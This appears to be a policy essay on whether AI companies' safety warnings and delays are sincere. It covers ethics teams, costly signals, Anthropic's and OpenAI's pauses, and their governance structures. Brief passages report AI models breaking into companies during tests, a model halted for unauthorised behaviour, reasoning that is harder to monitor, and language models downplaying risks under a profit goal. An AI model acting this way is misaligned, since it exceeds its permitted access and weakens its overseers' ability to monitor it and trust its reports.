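This is compatible with Chalkidis and Søgaard's finding that developers had paid attention to discrimination and hate speech from the start, because a company can test for bias and train its model to avoid slurs without letting a bad result stop a release. Such testing and training make the product more acceptable to customers, whereas stopping a release could cost sales.

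### Can one safeguard serve both concerns?

Some methods help with both present and future harms. Unlearning first attracted interest as a way to protect privacy, because EU law gives people a right to have their data erased. Researchers later used it to remove knowledge from models that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much technical safety research to an agenda of five problems. One of these, keeping systems reliable on data unlike their training data, includes facial recognition that works less well for people of colour because the training data contained too few of them.

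However, a shared method does not guarantee shared priorities. A company could use unlearning to remove knowledge of weapons from a model but ignore requests to erase personal data. Changing how a model behaves would also not fix other harms, such as poor labour conditions and environmental damage. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that ethics papers discuss labour conditions and the environment far more than safety papers do.

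There is also a case that future catastrophe is the more neglected problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question gave work on biased AI as one example of such research, about the same share wanted more priority, but fewer answered "much more". This is weak evidence of neglect because the survey measures what experts want rather than what companies do, and people misjudged by biased systems might answer differently.

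The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Its reviewers described this as an emerging current harm. A company can therefore take the risk of human extinction seriously, publish good safety research and still profit from military work that may hurt people now.

### Reviewers who cannot stop a launch

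An ethics team costs little if it can only give advice, and much more if it can delay a product. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that competition weakens such teams even when a company keeps its principles and review procedures. The company's commitment may be sincere, unlike in ethics washing, where a company adopts ethical language mainly for show.

Frimpong used public documents and news reports to compare the ethics structures at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The comparison covered whether those structures had authority, how much competition each company faced, whether staff could escalate concerns, and what happened. At Google, responsibility for ethics was spread across engineering, legal, policy and other departments, so nobody had clear authority to settle disputes. Meta's oversight often responded to problems after a release rather than preventing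 them. Frimpong concluded that ethics teams at all four companies were more visible than powerful.

The comparison describes this problem better than it explains it. Frimpong chose companies with known controversies and strong competition. He didn't compare them with any company under little competitive pressure, so he can't show that competition made the difference. He also worked alone and interviewed nobody. If an ethics team had quietly persuaded managers to delay a launch, the public record might not mention it.

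Microsoft is the weakest of Frimpong's cases. He concedes that conflict there is "less visible", yet he treats the company as evidence that even mature oversight can lose influence. If companies with and without visible conflict both support his theory, it is hard to know what evidence would count against it. But his practical suggestion does not depend on the theory. To judge an ethics team, an outsider can ask whether it has the power to delay a release and whether it has ever used that power.

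### Language models with a profit goal

Companies are starting to give some of this reviewing to AI. Eric So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, tested how a profit goal affects a model's judgment of risk. Eight language models played an assistant at a fictional cleaning-products company and read reports of ambiguous problems. In one report, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but a safety coordinator pointed out that the total was still below the threshold for telling the board.

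In some trials, the models' instructions included a paragraph that made profitability the main objective but warned against both needless alarms and missed risks. Across 3,600 trials, this paragraph made models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss a risk. The share of responses that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. Three of the eight models hardly changed, and every model reported an unmistakable danger whatever goal it was given. In a follow-up test, an equally forceful instruction to put safety first made almost no difference.

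The result matters to any company that lets a model decide which warnings reach its directors. But no human managers took part, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate the drift account, even on a small scale. A manager may know the injured workers, fear prosecution or remember an earlier accident, and may also want a bonus or a promotion. The experiment can't show whether these influences would make a person more or less cautious than the models. The models may also have learned their reasoning from what people in business write about profit, which may not match how managers behave.

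## Are warnings about AI danger a way to win customers or favourable rules?

Eric So's experiment tested whether a profit goal leads a language model to play down risks. According to the self-interest account, AI companies play up risks because warnings bring them customers or favourable laws. Critics who give this account disagree about how the warnings benefit the companies, and each version needs different evidence.

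### Danger as publicity

A company that warns that its model could break into a bank is also telling customers how capable the model is. *Same Song, New Ticker*, written by an often disappointed user of Anthropic's coding tools, treats Anthropic's warnings as this kind of advertising. It begins in 2019, when OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2. The paper adds that every warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. Amodei's first essay on slowing down appeared 10 days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and his second appeared on 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading.

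The writer admits having no proof that anyone planned this, and the dates are weaker evidence than they look. Between the essays, Anthropic launched models on 22 September and 9 November, published its listing documents on 26 October and went public on 19 November. Of the 80 days from 12 September to 30 November, 69 fell within 11 days of one of those events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have looked just as suspicious.

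Amodei mentioned in the second essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in the business software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The essay was about danger but also advertised Claude, although the passage that drew attention was about what Claude can build rather than the harm it might do.

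Companies do not always want this publicity. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google would probably have disclosed this sooner if such incidents were good advertising.

### Safety as a brand

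Another version of the charge is that companies warn about the dangers of powerful AI and then sell safeguards against them. Business Standard observes that they do both, which makes their public duty hard to separate from their commercial positioning. Quartz interpreted a January 2026 essay by Amodei as partly a "positioning statement".

Anthropic hardly denies this, since Amodei describes its "race to the top" as an attempt "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Competing for customers on safety works only if customers can tell a careful company from one that only looks careful. Sachin Panicker of Fulcrum Digital, a firm that builds on other companies' models, doubts that they can. He told Business Standard that the benchmarks, safety documents and guardrails often come from the same few vendors. He advises businesses to add their own oversight, and a firm like his can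 charge for that work.

Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, objects to the brand even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. He accuses the company of "tractability washing", meaning that its decision to build AI makes it seem acceptable for anybody to do so. Shapira thinks Anthropic makes the danger look too manageable, which is almost the reverse of the blogger's charge that it exaggerates the danger for publicity.

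### Rules that keep others out

The most serious charge is regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI czar, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation convenient for people in the White House who wanted faster development and for some of Anthropic's competitors. He thought Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

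Many of the other accusers also have something to lose from regulation:

- The investor Marc Andreessen, who backs start-ups, claimed in 2024 that officials had told him not to bother founding AI companies, because the government would allow only a few large ones. Transformer remarked that the claim needed a source.
- Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, said that Amodei's proposals of 30 November would let established companies write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).
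- China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies", as Alberto reports.

President Trump also rejected Amodei's September proposal, but the reason he gave, that America had to win the race, did not concern the companies' motives.

Max von Thun, who has no obvious commercial stake, directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he warns against letting the companies "form a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, finds the timing "very suspicious", because American companies began asking for a slowdown just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning customers can download, modify and run them on their own computers. Mozilla estimated in September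 that they were only a little over four months behind the best closed American models.

Von Thun and Loke both believe the companies' safety worries are genuine, so their version of the self-interest account doesn't require anyone to lie. People who sincerely fear AI may still find it easiest to believe in the remedies that help their own business.

Some of Amodei's remedies would help Anthropic more than others. His rules would cover only companies with models at or near the frontier, so a start-up that makes video tools would probably be exempt. The companies most at risk are those trying to reach the frontier with less money. If tests and evaluators cost each company $200 million a year, an invented figure, a challenger with annual revenue of $1 billion would pay 20% of it. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and, at that rate, would pay about 0.6% of its annual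 revenue.

Amodei's proposed waiting period, by contrast, would hurt Anthropic more than most companies. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a non-profit research group, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. A company whose models help it less would lose less by waiting. But if every company waits, the leader also stays ahead.

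A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

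In the November essay, Amodei wanted to give regulators broader power to block models and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed protecting companies from lawsuits if they comply with the rules, as thezvi notes approvingly. Anthropic may have changed its position because of criticism, since one of its lobbyists had promised revisions after the leak. Or it may have written one version for lawmakers and another for the public.

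The draft bill is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also weakens the capture charge. A company that wants to shut out competitors needs strict rules, and the draft would have made it hard to halt any model. It looks more like an attempt to get light rules for Anthropic itself. The economist Alex Tabarrok offers a different defence in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), arguing that real capture takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas the debate over AI rules is public and most people are wary of the industry. But Anthropic's draft became public only because someone leaked it.

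### Would an insincere company have paid?

Words are cheap, so outsiders can learn more from what a company gives up. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the paper that Altman thought was too kind to Anthropic. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down or breaks its promise. They describe four kinds:

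- Tying hands: making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs: paying a price at the start that the sender cannot recover.
- Instalment costs: agreeing to keep paying in future, for example by submitting to regular inspections.
- Reducible costs: paying at the start but recovering some of the money later, for example through research that also improves the product.

Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product, a decision that has been cited as an example of restraint. A company that cared only about sales would have been reluctant to give up the chance to be first.

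A costly action is evidence that a company believes its own warnings only if a company that didn't believe them would not have done the same. This depends on the action's cost minus any commercial benefit. Suppose that delaying a product costs $1 billion in lost sales and brings publicity worth $300 million. A company that cares only about money will not delay, but one that values the added safety at $2 billion will, so outsiders can tell which kind of company it is. If the publicity is worth $1.5 billion, both companies will delay, and outsiders can't tell them apart by the delay.

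### What OpenAI gave up

On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, but it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, launched that month, so it lost only the extra sales that a better model would have brought.

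A purely selfish company might also have shelved the model, because a second break-in like the one at Hugging Face could have led to lawsuits and driven customers away, especially after its own researchers had warned about the model. The decision is good evidence that internal warnings can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence of why the company heeded them.

OpenAI's September pause in training and evaluation is similar. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the 11-day pause was equal to about an eighth of it. Brockman also said that OpenAI had suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive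 after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI took both steps after incidents that it had to respond to somehow, so they are weaker signals than an unforced pause would be.

### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. If competitors are three months apart, as assumed earlier, six weeks is nearly half that gap. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic will probably recover some of the time.

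The financial cost is harder to estimate, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models. At the rate of the first half of 2026, six weeks of revenue came to about $3.8 billion. If the next model would raise revenue by a fifth, a six-week delay would cost about $750 million. Revenue has probably grown since then, and the real effect of a new model could be much larger or smaller. But Anthropic could easily afford even several times that amount, since it had $131 billion in cash before it raised another $81 billion by selling shares.

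Those shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise was worth roughly $180 billion to its owners. If the announcement caused just 1% of that rise, they gained more than the $750 million the delay might cost. But it may have caused less than 1%. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, and *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes.

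The better evidence of sincerity predates the listing. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, among the risks it described to potential investors. It also warned them that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce revenue. A company that wanted publicity from a delay would probably not have announced it in a list of risks for investors.

Anthropic's other steps vary in cost:

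- **Product releases.** The company put the general release of new frontier models on hold because its safeguards against misuse were too weak, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. This could be expensive, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays". But Anthropic had released updates to its top models, Mythos and Fable, ten days before the listing.
- **Staff.** Dozens of technical employees moved to safety and related work, mostly from teams that train and run models, and more than 100 others were due to follow. Anthropic pays them either way, so the cost is the progress they would otherwise have made.
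- **Security.** The company fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved its most sensitive models to isolated computers. A company that cared only about profit would also want to stop competitors from stealing its models, so this reveals little about motive.
- **A 14-day wait.** Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research on more capable ones for two weeks after training it. Even if the newest model accounted for all of the doubling in speed that METR estimated, two weeks at half speed would cost only one week of progress. The real cost should be lower, because older models can still help.

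### Promises about government power

Amodei's request for a law did Anthropic little harm on 30 November, but it could hurt the company later. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or use of a model whose safeguards do not match its abilities. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* notes that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. That made his request a more serious commitment than it would have been a year earlier, but it also gave Anthropic a reason to help shape a law that might pass anyway.

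Altman and Brockman asked for less. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and proof of adequate safeguards before a company passes each threshold. They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI agreed to publish its own results, which gives competitors some useful information. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that companies calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. The statement contains no numerical limit and does not specify who would enforce one.

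One of their proposals could hurt OpenAI itself. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, and OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI's models might therefore fail a strict standard early. But the proposal gives no number, so the company could still argue for a threshold that its own models pass.

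The two companies' statements also raise different suspicions. A government agency that licenses testers and blocks models could keep out new competitors. Standards that the leading companies agree on among themselves are closer to von Thun's cartel. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman had said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting. This makes it harder to accuse him of using safety to obtain a law, but it also leaves OpenAI free to change its mind.

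### How to tell the accounts apart

Every account can explain why a company might delay a model, but the accounts differ on when it would do so and what would make it stop delaying.

| Account | Prediction | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-camp | A delay happens when safety staff win an internal argument | Records of managers who wanted to go ahead and were overruled |
| Honesty | Leaders describe the delay differently in public and in private | An internal schedule that never had a November start date |
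| Drift | Delays get shorter as investors and bills add pressure | Training that starts in January with the safety work unfinished |
| Race | A company waits only if it is well ahead or its competitors wait too | A delay that ends early because a competitor launches a model |
| Self-interest | Companies choose cheap delays and announce them when it helps | Computing power for the training run that was not due until January |

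According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic still waited. That is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the race account, unless Anthropic thought it had a comfortable lead. The drift account fits somewhat better, because Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months in early 2026 but delayed the next model's training by only six weeks. However, the first delay was to the release of a finished model and the second was to the start of a training run, so they are hard to compare.

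Anthropic's accounts and contracts would help test the self-interest explanation. Moving a training run into January could shift some of its costs from 2026 to 2027, which might suit a newly listed company. The delay would save little if Anthropic had to pay for the chips anyway. If the chips were not ready in November, the delay cost almost nothing. Outside evaluators with access to internal schedules could check whether the chips were ready.

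Amodei has also said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Extending it while a competitor pulled ahead and Anthropic's shares fell would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than the original six-week delay.

### A self-serving rule can still be right

AI rules can benefit some companies and still reduce danger, just as a law requiring fire doors benefits the companies that make them and still stops fires. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim criticises the Chinese company DeepSeek for releasing its v3.2 model without publishing any safety tests. He thought the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But users can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. That is a good reason to require tests before release, even though the requirement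 would also help OpenAI and Anthropic.

It does not justify every rule that would help them. Von Thun opposes closing the market to Chinese AI, and a testing requirement would not do that. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten controls on exports of American technology such as AI chips. These would cost Anthropic little and could hold back its Chinese competitors, so his support isn't evidence that he is sincere. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked Amodei for an earlier call for such controls. Huang has a commercial interest too, because Nvidia sells the chips. Lawmakers have to decide whether the controls would reduce the danger, and they can't settle that by looking at either man's interests.

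Some objections to Amodei's plan would apply even if he had no financial stake in AI. Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could stop companies from gaming them. A costly signal answers neither objection, because it can show that Amodei believes in his plan but not that the plan would work.

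Lawmakers can also change a rule to reduce what its proposer gains. In the invented example of testing costs, Congress could charge each company the same percentage of its revenue instead of the same dollar amount. At Anthropic's rate of 0.6%, the challenger would pay about $6 million a year instead of $200 million.

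## Can a company's own structure protect its mission from its investors?

A company can also bind itself before any lawmaker acts, by appointing people who can overrule its investors. These mission guardians are directors or trustees whom investors do not choose, and who may put the company's stated mission ahead of investors' returns. OpenAI and Anthropic both have them. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School find three beliefs behind the idea: that a company should serve society as well as its owners, that directors chosen by investors will not do this, and that guardians can speak for society instead. But Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals" because society cannot dismiss those who misjudge its interests.

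### OpenAI's three structures

OpenAI was purely a nonprofit from 2015 until 2019, when it added a for-profit company that capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's directors controlled this company and chose their own successors. This structure was still in place when the directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023.

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to sell ordinary shares. It could not simply discard its nonprofit, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the nonprofit as a charity. In an interview with Gioino (2026) for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried said OpenAI's arrangement was the best the company could manage, given how it had started and how much money it needed. He added that nobody ever picked it as the best arrangement possible.

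OpenAI reached an agreement with the two attorneys general in October 2025. According to Fried, they require the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, to focus on safety and security. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Fried and Reiter describe the Foundation's powers over it:

- The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, and all but one of its own directors sit on that board.
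- It can veto major transactions.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can block anything OpenAI Group does that relates to safety or security.

OpenAI Group's directors must ignore investors' interests when they decide questions of safety and security. On other questions, they may put the mission ahead of profit.

Altman therefore answers to OpenAI Group's board, which answers to the Foundation. Investors cannot overrule either board. Fried thinks the guardians are hardly more constrained than they were in 2023. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, but he doubts this matters much while the Foundation keeps its vetoes. The overlap between the boards may matter more, because directors who have approved a launch as members of one board are unlikely to overrule themselves as members of the other.

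### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders chose to make it a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors must balance this purpose, and the interests of people the company affects, against stockholders' returns. This duty allows caution but rarely requires it, since directors could defend either a delay or a launch as a fair balance. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over that balance.

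The founders added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to influence the choice of those directors. It has five seats, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in place that October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. thezvi thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

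The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and must act through the directors they elect, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. A special share gives them a majority of the seven board seats, but they do not fully control the seat that creates that majority. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors and other stockholders elect three. The Trust also nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that director.

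The founders will probably control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to sit on it but exempts companies that a single holder controls. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. To dismiss her brother Dario, the Trust's three directors would normally need a fourth vote, either from the seventh director or from someone the founders had helped elect.

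The founders' power comes from the single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can decide how to vote it. If most of them cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public stockholders' votes. The share starts to lapse once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. International Business Times adds that it disappears after a 450-day transition.

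The Trust's share does not expire, so thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Until then, the structure protects the founders' idea of the mission from investors, but it offers much less protection if the founders themselves stray from the mission.

### Who can switch the Trust off?

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a large majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' agreement, as "a kind of failsafe". The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned how much power the Trust had if stockholders could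 change its powers without the trustees.

In early October 2026, loops found no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the public document that sets out the rights of each class of share. He concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The stock market listing seems to have changed who can use the override. Public stockholders together now hold at most 49.9% of ordinary votes, so in any vote counted that way, they could not form a large majority without the founders. thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees hold a special class of share for certain votes, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how many of their ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

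If thezvi is right, the override now protects the founders from the trustees more than it protects investors. At OpenAI in 2023, a popular chief executive and his staff defeated the board because the staff threatened to leave. A similar alliance at Anthropic could override the trustees by a vote. But if Dario Amodei misled the trustees and they acted against him, he would need the support of three other founders as well as the employees.

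| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Guardians** | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| **Who chooses them** | They choose their successors | They choose their successors |
| **Company directors they elect** | All | Three, plus a fourth if the nominating committee consents |
| **Power over a safety decision** | A committee can block it | They act through the directors they elect |
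| **Who can override them** | No investor | Apparently the founders and employees together |

### Selling shares without control

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed that day just above $97, 17% over the offer price of $83 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Dario Amodei promised the same day, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Anthropic reached the market before OpenAI, which had disclosed its own filing in June.

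The buyers could have read that their votes would almost never matter. OpenAI had justified its restructuring by arguing that investors needed more conventional shares. Anthropic's offering weakens that argument, at least for a company whose revenue is growing very fast. Founder control is also common. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

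However, a high share price does not mean that the Trust works, because investors who care only about money would pay most for a company if they expected its trustees never to intervene. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by HeadTopics, says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. Anthropic's success makes such a request harder to justify, but OpenAI could reply that its guardians are much stronger than Anthropic's and therefore worry investors more.

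### Guardians who do too little

Most legal scholars who criticise these arrangements expect the guardians to give in, because they gain nothing personally by resisting people who have a lot to withhold. Fried and Reiter cite the scholar Gad Weiss, who notes that investors can use their control of the next funding round to press a start-up to give safety less priority. Large partners and founders who are hard to replace can apply the same pressure. Fried and Reiter also cite Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who call the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic" when those directors lack shareholders' support or financial leverage. The Harvard Law Review's argument about employees and suppliers who hold equity is another version of this criticism.

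Anthropic's financial commitments give these critics some support. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. Anthropic could pay the $69.8 billion from its cash, but a director who wanted to hold back new models for several years would have to explain how the company would pay the rest.

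Some suppliers have a financial interest in whether Anthropic's structure can protect its mission from investors. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to six companies, including the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC. The chipmakers gain if Anthropic's shares rise, and if it or its cloud providers buy more chips.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may do too little, but they think guardians may also do too much, harming investors and defeating their own mission at the same time. They call this "double trouble", and their main example is an ice cream company.

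Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and mixed business with progressive causes. By 1999 the company's shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to divide control. It would appoint the chief executive and run finance and operations, while a separate board would guard the "social mission" and the integrity of the brand. Unilever had two of that board's 11 seats and could not remove the other nine directors, who chose their own successors.

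The board and Unilever kept their conflicts private for about 20 years. According to the board, the chief executive wanted to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, but the board's objection persuaded Unilever to keep it open.

Ben & Jerry's and Unilever broke openly over Israel. A licensee had made and sold the ice cream there since the late 1980s, including in territory that Israel has controlled since 1967. The board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided that sales in that territory were inconsistent with the brand's values. The licensee apparently could not stop selling only there, because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers based on where they live. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would let his licence expire at the end of 2022.

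Critics of the decision boycotted Unilever, and several American states sold its securities. Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell by 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months. Lawsuits followed, and its chief executive resigned. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the disputed territory for ever. Before the announcement, he had needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his licence, so the directors' decision made permanent the sales they wanted to end. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025.

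Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of these disputes. He may therefore know the facts better than most scholars do, but he may also be less detached.

He and Reiter think the directors had strayed from the mission they were supposed to guard. The founding documents listed causes such as sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and called the mission "nonpartisan". This risk is greater at AI companies, because a board could interpret "benefits all humanity" much more loosely than a written list of 11 priorities.

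### Was OpenAI in 2023 the same story?

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. In their account, the directors fired Altman "apparently in part for safety-related reasons" and nearly wiped out the investors. Altman then returned, most of the directors left, and researchers who cared about safety started competitors. They write that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe", the opposite of what the directors wanted.

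The evidence for a safety motive is disputed, and WilmerHale's review ruled out product safety as a cause. But part of the argument holds whatever the motive was. Even if the directors acted because they could not believe Altman, they failed by their own standard, since he kept his job and most of them lost their seats.

The claim that they made OpenAI less safe needs more evidence. Fried and Reiter base it on who left, and they count Mira Murati, who had been chief technology officer, among the most safety-minded researchers. Jan Leike made the most specific complaint, but it was about resources and priorities, so he might have left even if the board had not fired Altman.

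Investors also mostly faced a risk of losing money rather than an actual loss. OpenAI's planned share sale still closed three months after the firing, at a valuation only slightly below the planned one, and by May 2026 the company was worth more than ten times as much. Unilever's shareholders did lose money, but many things can change the value of a company that size over six months, so the boycott may explain only part of the loss.

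### Too much power, or too little?

Fried and Reiter call the guardians at both companies "fully insulated" because investors had no legal way to remove them. Yet the guardians lost both times. Unilever worked around directors it could not dismiss, and staff and Microsoft made it impossible for OpenAI's directors to continue. In each case the guardians had enough authority to start a conflict, but the mission suffered because the other side could reverse their decision. A supporter of guardians could conclude that they need more power rather than less.

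Fried and Reiter instead prefer Anthropic's override, which they call a "kill switch". Fried expects guardians who fear dismissal to "back off" when investors strongly object.

Suppose a guardian can block the release of a model that would do 10 units of harm. If she keeps her seat, she expects to prevent another 30 units in later years. If stockholders remove her for blocking the model, they will also release it, and she will have prevented nothing. If the probability of removal is *p*, blocking prevents (1 − *p*) × 40 units on average, while staying quiet prevents 30. She will block only if *p* is below 25%. If the model would do 40 units of harm instead of 10, blocking would prevent (1 − *p*) × 70 on average, and she would block only if *p* were below about 57%.

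The override therefore discourages rash or minor interventions, as Fried and Reiter intend. But if guardians are likely enough to be removed, it also discourages them from acting against a very dangerous model. Fried and Reiter concede that the override makes guardians less able to pursue their mission. They also say they don't know whether society is better off with fully insulated guardians at OpenAI, because their main concern is the risk to companies and investors.

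The example also applies to guardians whom nobody can legally remove. At OpenAI in November 2023, the override was a letter signed by hundreds of employees, and *p* turned out to be close to one.

Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted 21 years before it failed and OpenAI's lasted four, while Anthropic's has not faced a serious test. The two failures show that such structures can go badly wrong, but three companies are too few to estimate how often they do. The years without public conflict may also include successes, because a guardian who persuades managers in private leaves no public record. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely. Fried told Gioino that others might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years.

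### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are different

The number three also depends on Fried and Reiter's definition, which covers only companies whose missions were sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start. This excludes Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which are controlled by mission-driven bodies but have no outside investors to harm. It also excludes the chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, which are controlled by the Hershey Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, respectively. Both have outside investors, but Fried and Reiter consider their controllers' missions "highly aligned" with what investors want.

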